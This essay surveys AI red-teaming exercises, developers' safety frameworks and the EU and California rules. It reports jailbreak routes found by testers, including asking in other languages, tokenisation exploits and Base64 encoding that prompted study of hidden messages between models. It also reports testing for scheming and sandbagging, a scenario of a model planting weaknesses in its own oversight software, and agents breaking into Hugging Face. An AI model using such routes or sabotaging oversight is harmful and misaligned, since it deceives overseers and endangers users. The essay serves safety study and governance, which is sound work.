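In October 2024, Humane Intelligence and a US government partner held a smaller exercise at CAMLIS, a conference on machine learning in information security. They chose testers from the 30 best scorers in the online exercise, divided them into two teams and had them attack systems from four companies. One tester, who has a humanities doctorate and describes the event in *Red Teaming 2*, was struck that someone with that background could now break a company's model by choosing the right words.

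The testers had to produce harmful outputs in six categories from NIST's list of generative-AI risks and judge how useful the list was for red teaming in each category. Red teams often work from such lists, but organisers rarely ask them whether the lists are useful.

According to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, the testers found 139 new ways around the systems' safeguards, and some of NIST's categories were too vague to use in practice. NIST did not publish the report. *unofficial publication* (2025), by one of the report's authors, confirms that the report documented the weaknesses and how the testers exploited them. Without the report, it's hard to tell which categories were vague or what the testers would have preferred.

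Even this short conclusion helps people who write hazard lists. If a row in the shop's table says only "harmful advice", two testers could disagree about whether the same reply about a faulty heater belongs there, and a third might not know what to try. A row that describes a customer who is still using a product after reporting smoke gives them a specific situation to test.

Besides having vague categories, a list can leave out a category altogether. The CAMLIS exercise was less suited to revealing omissions because its testers had instructions to look for six named kinds of harm. To check for omissions, the shop could ask its testers to match each finding to a row in the table and set aside any that match nothing. If they set aside many findings, the shop has probably missed a loss or a hazard. If testers keep putting similar findings in different rows, the rows need clearer wording.

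Like other counts of findings, the number 139 needs caution because it depends on what counts as one weakness. For example, testers got Meta's Llama model to give information about joining terrorist groups by asking in Russian, Marathi, Telugu or Gujarati. One person might count this as four weaknesses, and another as one weakness in how the model's safety training carries over to other languages. The number also doesn't show how many of the weaknesses the companies' own red teams would have found in the same two days.

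A developer could find out what outside testers add with fairly little effort by comparing their findings with its own. The Frontier Model Forum suggests giving outside testers a record of known vulnerabilities so they don't waste effort on them. That's sensible if the developer only wants new findings, but then it can't use the overlap between the two teams' findings to estimate how many vulnerabilities both have missed. It could wait a few days before sharing the record.

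### What local testers know

In Singapore's exercise, the testers wrote the list of risks themselves. The government's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) and Humane Intelligence brought together 54 specialists from nine Asian countries, in fields such as linguistics, sociology and cultural studies. In workshops before the testing, the specialists identified which stereotypes caused most concern in each country. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* lists each country's main concerns, including caste for India and physical appearance for South Korea.

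The specialists then spent half a day testing four language models in English and their own languages. They posed as ordinary users, not attackers, and still got 1,335 biased answers. Questions with a flattering slant, such as which South Korean province has the prettiest people, were particularly good at drawing out bias. Over 300 more people took part online.

This was a simple form of risk identification followed by targeted red teaming, and outsiders did both. A developer in California might not have thought of caste, and probably wouldn't have known which remarks about it are offensive. But the same people wrote the list and ran the tests, so they had little chance of finding a bias that none of them had considered.

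Two of the results also partly reflect how IMDA organised the exercise. Testers needed only one prompt for 86.1% of their successes, but IMDA had set the scoring to encourage single prompts, which are easier to turn into automated tests. Regional languages accounted for 69.4% of successes, but this figure is not the success rate of prompts in those languages. Testers who were more comfortable in Thai than in English may have written more, or better, prompts in Thai. IMDA acknowledges that the testers' language skills influenced the figure and treats the results as indicative.

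A second exercise, in January 2026, allows a better comparison. More than 80 testers from 14 countries tried to extract secrets from seven simulated applications, first built in English and then translated into the regional languages. IMDA's *Challenge Report* (2026) gives success rates per attempt for four kinds of attack:

| What the attack exploited | English | Regional languages (average) |
|---|---|---|
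| Poor recognition of what the user intends | 48.2% | 58.9% |
| The way the system splits text into small units | 21.6% | 52.5% |
| Social and cultural conventions | 37.6% | 26.3% |
| Context that competes with the system's rules | 46.3% | 47.3% |

IMDA concludes that protections in languages other than English are inadequate. The figures clearly support this for two kinds of attack. A third kind worked about equally well in English and the other languages, and attacks based on social and cultural conventions worked better in English, where local knowledge should have helped least. Machine translation may also account for some of the gap, since IMDA used it for the regional versions, although its partner institutes checked the results. The applications ran on two openly available models, so other companies' models may behave differently.

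The Vietnamese testers' experience is perhaps more instructive than the averages. They quickly found a weakness in the Vietnamese applications and finished the easy tasks within 30 minutes. The same approach didn't work on other testers' applications, in languages such as Malay. IMDA concludes that each language has its own weak points. If this holds more widely, the shop can't test its agent in one foreign language and assume the results apply to the rest.

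The 2026 testers had local knowledge, and IMDA also gave them all a training session on possible attacks beforehand to ensure a basic level of technical skill. The training probably helped linguists and sociologists take part, but it may also have made their methods more alike.

### How OpenAI recruits and equips outside testers

OpenAI chooses its external red teamers to suit the model. For GPT-4, the priorities included natural science, cybersecurity and whether the model would act on its own or seek power. For the image generator DALL-E 3, misleading images and biased portrayals of people mattered more. Ahmad and colleagues suggest also considering testers' profession, education, age, gender, languages and location. Outside testers may be individual experts, academic groups or specialist firms, and some developers hold public contests with prizes.

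The testers' instructions may describe the model, its known limits, any safeguards and the areas OpenAI wants them to examine. OpenAI also chooses how they access the model. The API lets them send many prompts automatically, while the ordinary product is closer to what customers see. OpenAI has also used tools that show several answers side by side. A form produces tidy data, but testers explore more freely in a chat window.

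What a third-party red team can add depends largely on which version of the system it tests. Testing an early version without safeguards can give warning of dangerous abilities, but only the released system has all the protections, including monitoring that detects misuse and leads to action against users. By the time testers can examine that system, the public is already using it. It is therefore difficult for a single exercise to both provide early warning and test the complete system.

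External testers' findings can lead to new tests as well as repairs. Testers discovered that GPT-4 could encode and decode text in formats such as Base64, which represents data as ordinary characters. OpenAI then studied whether one model could pass a hidden message to another. A hazard analyst could similarly add hidden messages to a control diagram as a new kind of communication.

#### An open choice of methods

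OpenAI doesn't treat all outside testing as red teaming. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reserves that term for work that puts particular safeguards under stress, and describes three other arrangements:

- Independent laboratories evaluate a model's abilities in areas such as biology, computer security and scheming.
- Reviewers examine OpenAI's own methods and evidence.
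- Subject experts try out the model on tasks from their own field and rate how much it helps.

The laboratories' work for OpenAI is closer to targeted testing than to open-ended red teaming, in which the testers also choose the subject. OpenAI calls it "open-ended testing" because the laboratories use their own methods, but each laboratory reaches a conclusion about a particular ability. A laboratory that can measure hacking ability however it likes still has no reason to check what the model tells people about heaters, although the laboratories may well notice other problems along the way.

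Outside laboratories tested GPT-5 on autonomous work, scheming and deception, planning laboratory experiments, and cyberattacks. OpenAI gave them early versions of the model and some of its own results. Biology and security testers could try the model with and without safeguards. Several groups could also read the model's written reasoning, which may reveal that it is deliberately doing badly on a test. OpenAI thinks this behaviour might be detectable only there, so the access a developer grants can affect which hazards outsiders find.

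OpenAI used outside reviewers for gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and retrain. It ran an experiment to find out how dangerous the model could become if somebody retrained it for harmful purposes. Few outside groups have the equipment to repeat such an experiment, so OpenAI spent several weeks sharing the details with reviewers and collecting their recommendations. It changed the procedure in response, and published which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected others. A developer could have its hazard analysis reviewed in the same way, and an outside reader may notice a missing controller in an hour.

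The subject experts worked with a version of OpenAI's model that would answer any request. Biologists invented their own scenarios from start to finish, which gave OpenAI some that its staff hadn't written. They then rated how much the model would help a motivated beginner. But these ratings relied on experts imagining what a beginner would find difficult, which they may have forgotten.

NIST describes a public contest, run by the security company Gray Swan, in which people tried to hijack 13 leading models. NIST's AI centre analysed the results with Britain's AI Security Institute and several developers. A contest like this gives outsiders a wide choice of tactics, and models are easier to compare when many people attack them under the same rules.

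### Who controls the exercise

Unless a law requires otherwise, developers decide when to bring in outsiders and how much they can examine. The Frontier Model Forum recommends giving assessors "only the minimum information necessary", to protect assets including training data and the model itself. Those are worth protecting from theft, but the refund agent's worst problems were in its surroundings, such as an approver who sees only the agent's summary. If the shop gives testers only a chat window, they may never learn that the approver exists.

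Third-party red teams also have limited time. The Singapore testers had three hours in 2026, and the CAMLIS testers had two days. Testers can find a false refund in that time, but they can't observe staff gradually granting more exceptions over several months. Outside analysts may have to look for such problems in a company's documents, as in the study of a generic AI company.

The developer also decides what to do with the results. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that OpenAI and its testers may disagree about what counts as acceptable behaviour. After a red-teaming campaign, the company determines which findings violate its existing policies and whether the others call for a new one. An outside team may be quite independent during testing but have no influence afterwards. Ahmad and colleagues recommend pairing red teaming with outside standards for acceptable risk and a way to hold developers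 accountable for the risks testers find.

#### What outsiders can publish

OpenAI's outside assessors sign confidentiality agreements, and OpenAI reviews their publications for secrets and factual errors. Under contract terms OpenAI has published, assessors may publish non-commercial research only with OpenAI's written approval. Results from a model version that isn't available to the public are confidential, so an assessor who finds a serious flaw in an early version needs permission to describe it if OpenAI releases a different one. Under another published excerpt, most confidentiality obligations end after two years, but those covering trade secrets continue.

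Some of these restrictions are reasonable, because a report on an unfixed weakness could help attackers. METR, Apollo Research and the security firm Irregular have published assessments of OpenAI's models after such a review. But readers see only the reports that passed it, and can't tell from them whether OpenAI delayed, changed or rejected others. The missing CAMLIS report shows that having a government partner doesn't guarantee publication either.

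#### Money and early access

OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, in money or free use of its models, though some decline. It says payment never depends on the results. This removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but a firm that hopes for another contract may still hesitate to embarrass its client. Refusing payment doesn't remove every incentive, because assessors may also depend on early access, which they could lose. Ahmad and colleagues warn that this access may give testers a head start in research or business.

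Unpaid testing favours people who can afford to take part. Red teaming also exposes testers to disturbing material, which may be hardest on members of the groups it targets. Ahmad and colleagues recommend fair pay, informed consent and mental health support. A shop testing how its agent treats vulnerable customers should probably budget for all three.

#### Bringing outsiders in earlier

Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues interviewed 26 people and observed three public red-teaming events for *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*. They see timing as the main limitation of public exercises, because they found that the public could test finished systems but not help shape those still in development. They want red teams to examine the organisation that builds a model and the society that uses it, and to borrow more from safety engineering.

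Hazard analysis offers a fairly simple way to do this, because the first step of an STPA needs no working system and very little technical knowledge. If the shop's staff had invited a few customers and someone from the fire service to help choose the losses, they might have included injuries before the agent told anyone to plug in a faulty heater.

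## Do developers and regulators ask for both?

The EU's rules come closest to requiring both hazard analysis and open-ended red teaming, although they leave the choice of technique to the developer. Developers' own safety frameworks include very little about searching for risks that nobody has named. The company that built the model behind a refund agent, for example, has probably published such a framework and may also be subject to laws in Europe and California.

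### A scheme with room for both

Campos and colleagues divide risk identification into three parts:

1. The developer classifies known risks, using the research literature and catalogues such as MIT's AI Risk Repository. It may leave out a risk only if scientists agree that the risk is negligible or unlikely to apply to the model, and it has to record why.
2. It looks for unknown risks through open-ended red teaming, both in-house and third-party. The testers need a systematic way of exploring the model, as well as enough time, expertise and access. The developer also promises not to interfere with outsiders' findings or suppress them.
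3. It models the risks, which means working out step by step how each one could lead to harm. Campos and colleagues suggest combining fault trees and event trees, as nuclear engineers do.

The third part uses the results of the other two. Suppose testers find that a model tells people to plug in faulty heaters. The developer's staff would first check whether this is a serious problem or a one-off. They might sketch possible causes on a fishbone diagram. Because a full risk model takes more work, they would build one only if the finding held up.

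In this scheme, the developer uses risk models to set its limits. It starts with a risk it is willing to accept, such as a 10% chance per year that its AI model enables somebody to damage critical infrastructure. It then works out which test score would indicate danger and how strong the safeguards must be at that point. Suppose the test measures how well the model writes its own attack code, and red teamers discover that the model can do as much damage with hacking tools that anyone can download. The score would stay below the limit even though the danger had grown. Unless somebody adds the finding to the risk model, the developer will keep relying on a test that misses this danger.

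One weakness of the scheme is that most of the techniques it names start from a harm or event that somebody has already thought of. It gives no separate role to HAZOP and STPA, which search a system's description for new hazards. Finding new hazards therefore depends heavily on the literature and the red team.

### What twelve developers promise

At a May 2024 summit in Seoul, sixteen AI companies agreed to publish safety frameworks, and four more joined later. By December 2025, twelve had done so, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Stelling and colleagues, mostly from the nonprofit SaferAI, assessed these twelve frameworks against 65 criteria they derived from Campos and colleagues' scheme.

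The researchers gave each framework a score from 0% to 100% on each criterion. A framework that doesn't mention a practice gets 0%, and one that barely mentions it gets 10%. Partial treatment with few details gets 25%, moderate treatment gets 50%, and anything higher requires substantial detail. A firm promise scores better than a phrase such as "we may consider". The researchers then averaged the scores, weighting each criterion by its importance.

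The median score for risk identification was 16%. OpenAI's framework did best with 32%, while those of Cohere, Microsoft and Naver got 7%. The parts of risk identification varied a lot:

| What the framework should contain | Scores | Closest examples |
|---|---|---|
| A choice of known risks to track | Up to 63% | OpenAI divides the risks of autonomous AI into several kinds |
| A process for finding unknown risks | 0–10% | Amazon and G42 hint that red teaming may reveal new risks |
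| Risk models | 4–41% | Meta publishes threat scenarios, and xAI lists five steps towards a biological or chemical weapon |
| A way to feed red-team findings into risk models | 0–10% | None |

Stelling and colleagues also calculated what a company would score if it copied the best competitor's practice on each criterion. It would get 47% for risk identification, nearly three times the median. But copying wouldn't help it find unknown risks, because none of the twelve companies has a process for that worth copying. No company promised not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings.

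The companies also seldom explain why their frameworks leave a risk out. Nine of the twelve track between two and four areas of risk, usually including cyberattacks and weapons capable of mass casualties. Cohere is an exception. It excludes risks such as models replicating themselves because it considers research on how likely these risks are to be immature.

#### Promises and practice

These scores measure what companies have promised in one type of document, which may differ from what they do. OpenAI has described giving outside testers open-ended instructions, yet it scored no more than 10% for finding unknown risks because its framework doesn't commit it to doing this. Stelling and colleagues gave Anthropic no credit for open-ended red teaming that it described in 2022, since they couldn't tell whether the practice had continued. A company may also do less than it promised. xAI released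 its Grok 4 model without a model card, the document that reports a model's test results, despite having promised to share such results.

A company with a bad process could also score well, because the researchers checked whether a framework describes a practice, not whether the practice works. SaferAI also marked companies against its own ideal, which it took from industries with decades of experience. A score of 16% therefore means that a framework is far from that ideal, not that the company finds 16% of its risks.

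Even with these caveats, the near-zero scores are informative. Twelve companies wrote these documents separately, several at length, and none committed to looking for risks outside its list. A manager under pressure to release a model could therefore cancel the open-ended testing without breaking any promise.

Some of the documents have since changed. Stelling and colleagues assessed the May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, but Anthropic published a separate compliance framework in December 2025 and a new version of the policy in February 2026. The scores don't apply to those later documents. The researchers also found that some companies had weakened earlier commitments without a clear justification, so a newer framework isn't necessarily stronger.

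### What the EU's Code of Practice asks for

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", meaning a risk specific to the most advanced models and capable of large-scale harm. A Code of Practice explains how to meet these duties. Independent experts led the drafting of its safety chapter and assumed it would apply to about five to fifteen companies. According to METR, the signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI.

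The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the text. These are the parts that concern hazard analysis and red teaming:

| Part of the Code | What the company has to do |
|---|---|
| Measure 2.1 | Identify systemic risks by a structured process |
| Measure 2.2 | Write scenarios in which each risk could lead to harm |
| Measure 3.1 | Gather information from outside the model, such as incident records and interviews |
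| Measure 3.2 | Evaluate the model, with open-ended testing as part of the work |
| Measure 3.3 | Model each risk, using the scenarios and the information gathered |
| Measure 3.4 | Estimate how likely and how severe the harm is |
| Measure 3.5 | Monitor the model after release and give independent evaluators free access |
| Appendix 3.5 | Have qualified outsiders evaluate the model as well, normally before release |

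For Measure 2.1, a company starts with five broad types of risk, including risks to public health and to fundamental rights, and lists what its model could contribute to each. It then considers the nature of each risk, such as how fast the harm could spread and whether anyone could reverse it. It also considers the sources of risk, such as the model's ability to deceive people or its access to tools. Whatever the result, the company must include four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

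This is a loose form of hazard analysis. The list of sources resembles the capabilities and affordances that aspect-oriented hazard analysis starts with. But the Code has nothing like the guide words of HAZOP or the four types of unsafe control action in STPA, which require analysts to work through every combination. Measure 3.3 requires "at least state-of-the-art risk modelling methods" without naming any.

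#### Open-ended testing, but of what?

The Code requires open-ended testing, which goes well beyond what Stelling and colleagues found in the frameworks. This testing should aim at "identifying unexpected behaviours, capability boundaries, or emergent properties". The Code lists red teaming separately, as one of several methods a company may choose for its evaluations.

However, the Code places this testing under risk analysis, which a company carries out for each risk it has already identified. The testing's stated purpose is to improve the understanding of that risk. Campos and colleagues place it under risk identification instead. A company could follow the Code by letting testers explore freely how its model might assist a cyberattack, without ever asking them to look for anything unrelated to cyberattacks.

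A company can still add an unexpected risk to its list, because it has to consider relevant information about the model, serious incidents and near misses when it identifies risks. If it finds a risk unacceptable, it has to identify risks again after adding safeguards. It repeats the process until every identified risk is acceptable, according to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. But a company that finds all its risks acceptable in the first round has no such reason to return to its list.

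The connection from testing to modelling is clearer. Measure 3.3 requires the company to take into account what it gathered during the analysis, including its evaluation results. Under the Code, the steps may also overlap, and companies may need to repeat them. This is close to the loop between testers and analysts that the shop used, and none of the twelve frameworks provided that link.

#### Outsiders and their limits

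The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, whereas the testers at the CAMLIS conference had two days. It also says evaluators should get the model's written reasoning where appropriate, and a version of the model with few safeguards if one exists.

A company doesn't need outside evaluators if its model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if it searches early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and still can't appoint anyone qualified. In the second case, it has to allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

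Evaluators who test a model after release also get some protection if they publish. The company may not retaliate against those who follow its disclosure rules, which normally cannot delay publication by more than 30 business days. This protects testers much more than a contract that requires the developer's written approval to publish.

The Code is less useful to the shop. It covers models, not the systems other businesses build with them, although developers should consider the software around a model as far as they can reasonably foresee it. False refunds or a single house fire are also unlikely to count as systemic risks.

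### How enforcement stands

Signing the Code is voluntary, and following it doesn't conclusively prove that a company has obeyed the AI Act, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*. The Act's own duties are binding and have applied since August 2025, but the European Commission couldn't enforce them for the first year.

That changed on 2 August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Its AI Office, which does this work, sent the first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By mid-October, incidents at AI labs had become what Euronews calls the first test of enforcement (*EU’s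 AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026).

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face just before the new powers took effect. Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU learned of the break-in from a company blog post. 高 (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, published by the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, that Benifei called on the AI Office to use its powers more actively.

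Staffing may limit what the office can check. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people when enforcement began, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter had recommended 100 people for the AI Office's safety unit. A small team can confirm that a company has written risk scenarios, but it takes far longer to judge whether the scenarios are good or whether the testers were free to test as they chose.

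The EU has postponed its requirements for high-risk AI systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. These requirements cover particular systems and uses, where FMEA and HAZOP are easier to apply.

### California and the standards bodies

California took a different approach with SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, a year after he vetoed a predecessor. Gluck (2025) notes in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* that New York's legislature had passed a similar bill that June. SB 53 puts its heaviest duties on developers that build the most advanced models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. These developers must publish a safety framework that also covers models they use only internally. The law also sets rules for reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers.

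SB 53 relies mainly on disclosure. A company explains how it assesses catastrophic risks, and the state can fine it up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework. The fines give public promises some force they previously lacked, but they also give cautious companies a reason to remove specific promises. A company that promises two weeks of open-ended red teaming before every release may owe a fine if it skips the testing once, whereas a violation would be much harder to prove if it had promised only "appropriate testing".

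The law leaves a possible route for more specific methods, because it requires companies to describe how they incorporate national and international standards and industry best practice. Under the EU's Code, companies may also be able to rely on international standards. A good standard that combined hazard analysis with red teaming could therefore influence developers in both places without any change to the law.

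For now, the available standards are mostly general. Campos and colleagues suggest drawing on two international standards for managing AI and its risks, ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO/IEC 23894. Ziosi and colleagues take their vocabulary from ISO's general standard on risk terms, but concentrate on measures that reduce harm. They leave out options such as transferring a risk to someone else, which ISO's broader approach to risk management allows. For example, a company could insure itself against lawsuits over a faulty model, but this would not make the model less dangerous.

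In 2026, government institutes published more practical guidance, including NIST's planning manual for evaluations and the Japan AI Safety Institute's revised guide for AI agents. Japan's guidance goes furthest in connecting written risk scenarios to attacks, but developers can ignore it without penalty.

### METR's model framework

A company that wants to follow these rules can start from METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)*, a public-domain template written as if by an imaginary developer, with blanks to fill in. The first version, from April 2025, followed a late draft of the EU's Code and provided for both hazard analysis and red teaming.

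For hazard analysis, the imaginary developer writes detailed scenarios for each systemic risk. They describe how the harm could happen, whether through carelessness or deliberate misuse, and what capabilities and circumstances would make it possible. In one scenario, a company uses a model to automate its research. The model also writes much of the software that is supposed to oversee it, so it could plant hidden weaknesses in the models that governments and businesses use.

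The template has a whole section on open-ended red teaming. The developer invites academics, security researchers, civil society groups and people the model might affect, and gives them freedom to look for new kinds of misuse and unexpected failures. It promises, under the heading "Integration of findings", to analyse what they discover, include it in its risk assessments and use it to improve later evaluations. Stelling and colleagues looked for almost exactly this in the real frameworks and didn't find it.

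METR removed the separate section when it rewrote the template in August 2025 to match the final Code, but kept a promise of open-ended testing "to discover unexpected behaviors and properties" in the summary. It removed that promise in November, when it revised the template again to cover SB 53. The Code still required the testing, so developers that had signed it couldn't stop testing. But companies tend to copy what is in a template, and a clause is easier to overlook than a full section with named participants.

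METR warns against treating the template as advice. In the November version, it writes that it doesn't believe the document is state-of-the-art or reduces risks to acceptable levels. The template shows what following the rules might look like, and METR evidently thinks a careful developer should do more.

### Should the rules name the methods?

The talk *The EU Code of Practice* explains that a standard can either prescribe methods or set goals and let companies decide how to reach them. The talk praises the Code for concentrating on goals, which leaves room for better methods.

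The best argument for prescribing methods is that when twelve developers chose their own, none promised to search for unknown risks. "State-of-the-art" is also a weak requirement because there is so little evidence about which technique finds the most hazards. A company could defend almost any method, and an inspector would struggle to prove it wrong. If the rule required an STPA, the inspector could ask for the control structure and look for missing controllers. Two companies that used the same method would also be easier to compare.

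Stelling and colleagues found that OpenAI and Anthropic both allowed themselves to consider competitors' practices when deciding whether their own safeguards were adequate. If one company cuts back, the others may then have an excuse to follow. A prescribed minimum would limit how far they could cut back.

One argument against prescribing methods is that regulators could easily choose the wrong ones. In 2023, Koessler and Schuett left FMEA and HAZOP off their list for AI companies and were cautious about STPA. A law written then might have required risk matrices and fishbone diagrams, and companies would still have to use them. Prescribed methods can also turn into paperwork, as with the testers in China who worked through lists of forbidden words. To leave room for improvement, the Code recognises alternative methods that achieve equal or better safety more efficiently. Anthropic also argues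 for flexibility, with a minimum set of transparency standards. It has an obvious interest in flexible rules, but its argument could still be right.

Goals work best when someone can measure whether a company has met them. In aviation, the US regulator requires catastrophic failures to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Engineers can estimate that rate from the failure rates of parts and decades of flight records. Risk identification has no equivalent measure, because nobody can count the hazards a developer has missed. A rule requiring developers to find 90% of their hazards would therefore be impossible to enforce.

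This favours requiring certain activities but leaving the choice of techniques open, which is roughly what the Code does. The AI Office could make the requirement much firmer without choosing between STPA and HAZOP. It could ask each company which findings from open-ended testing matched no risk on its list, and how it changed its risk models as a result, because a company whose testers and analysts worked separately would have very little to report.
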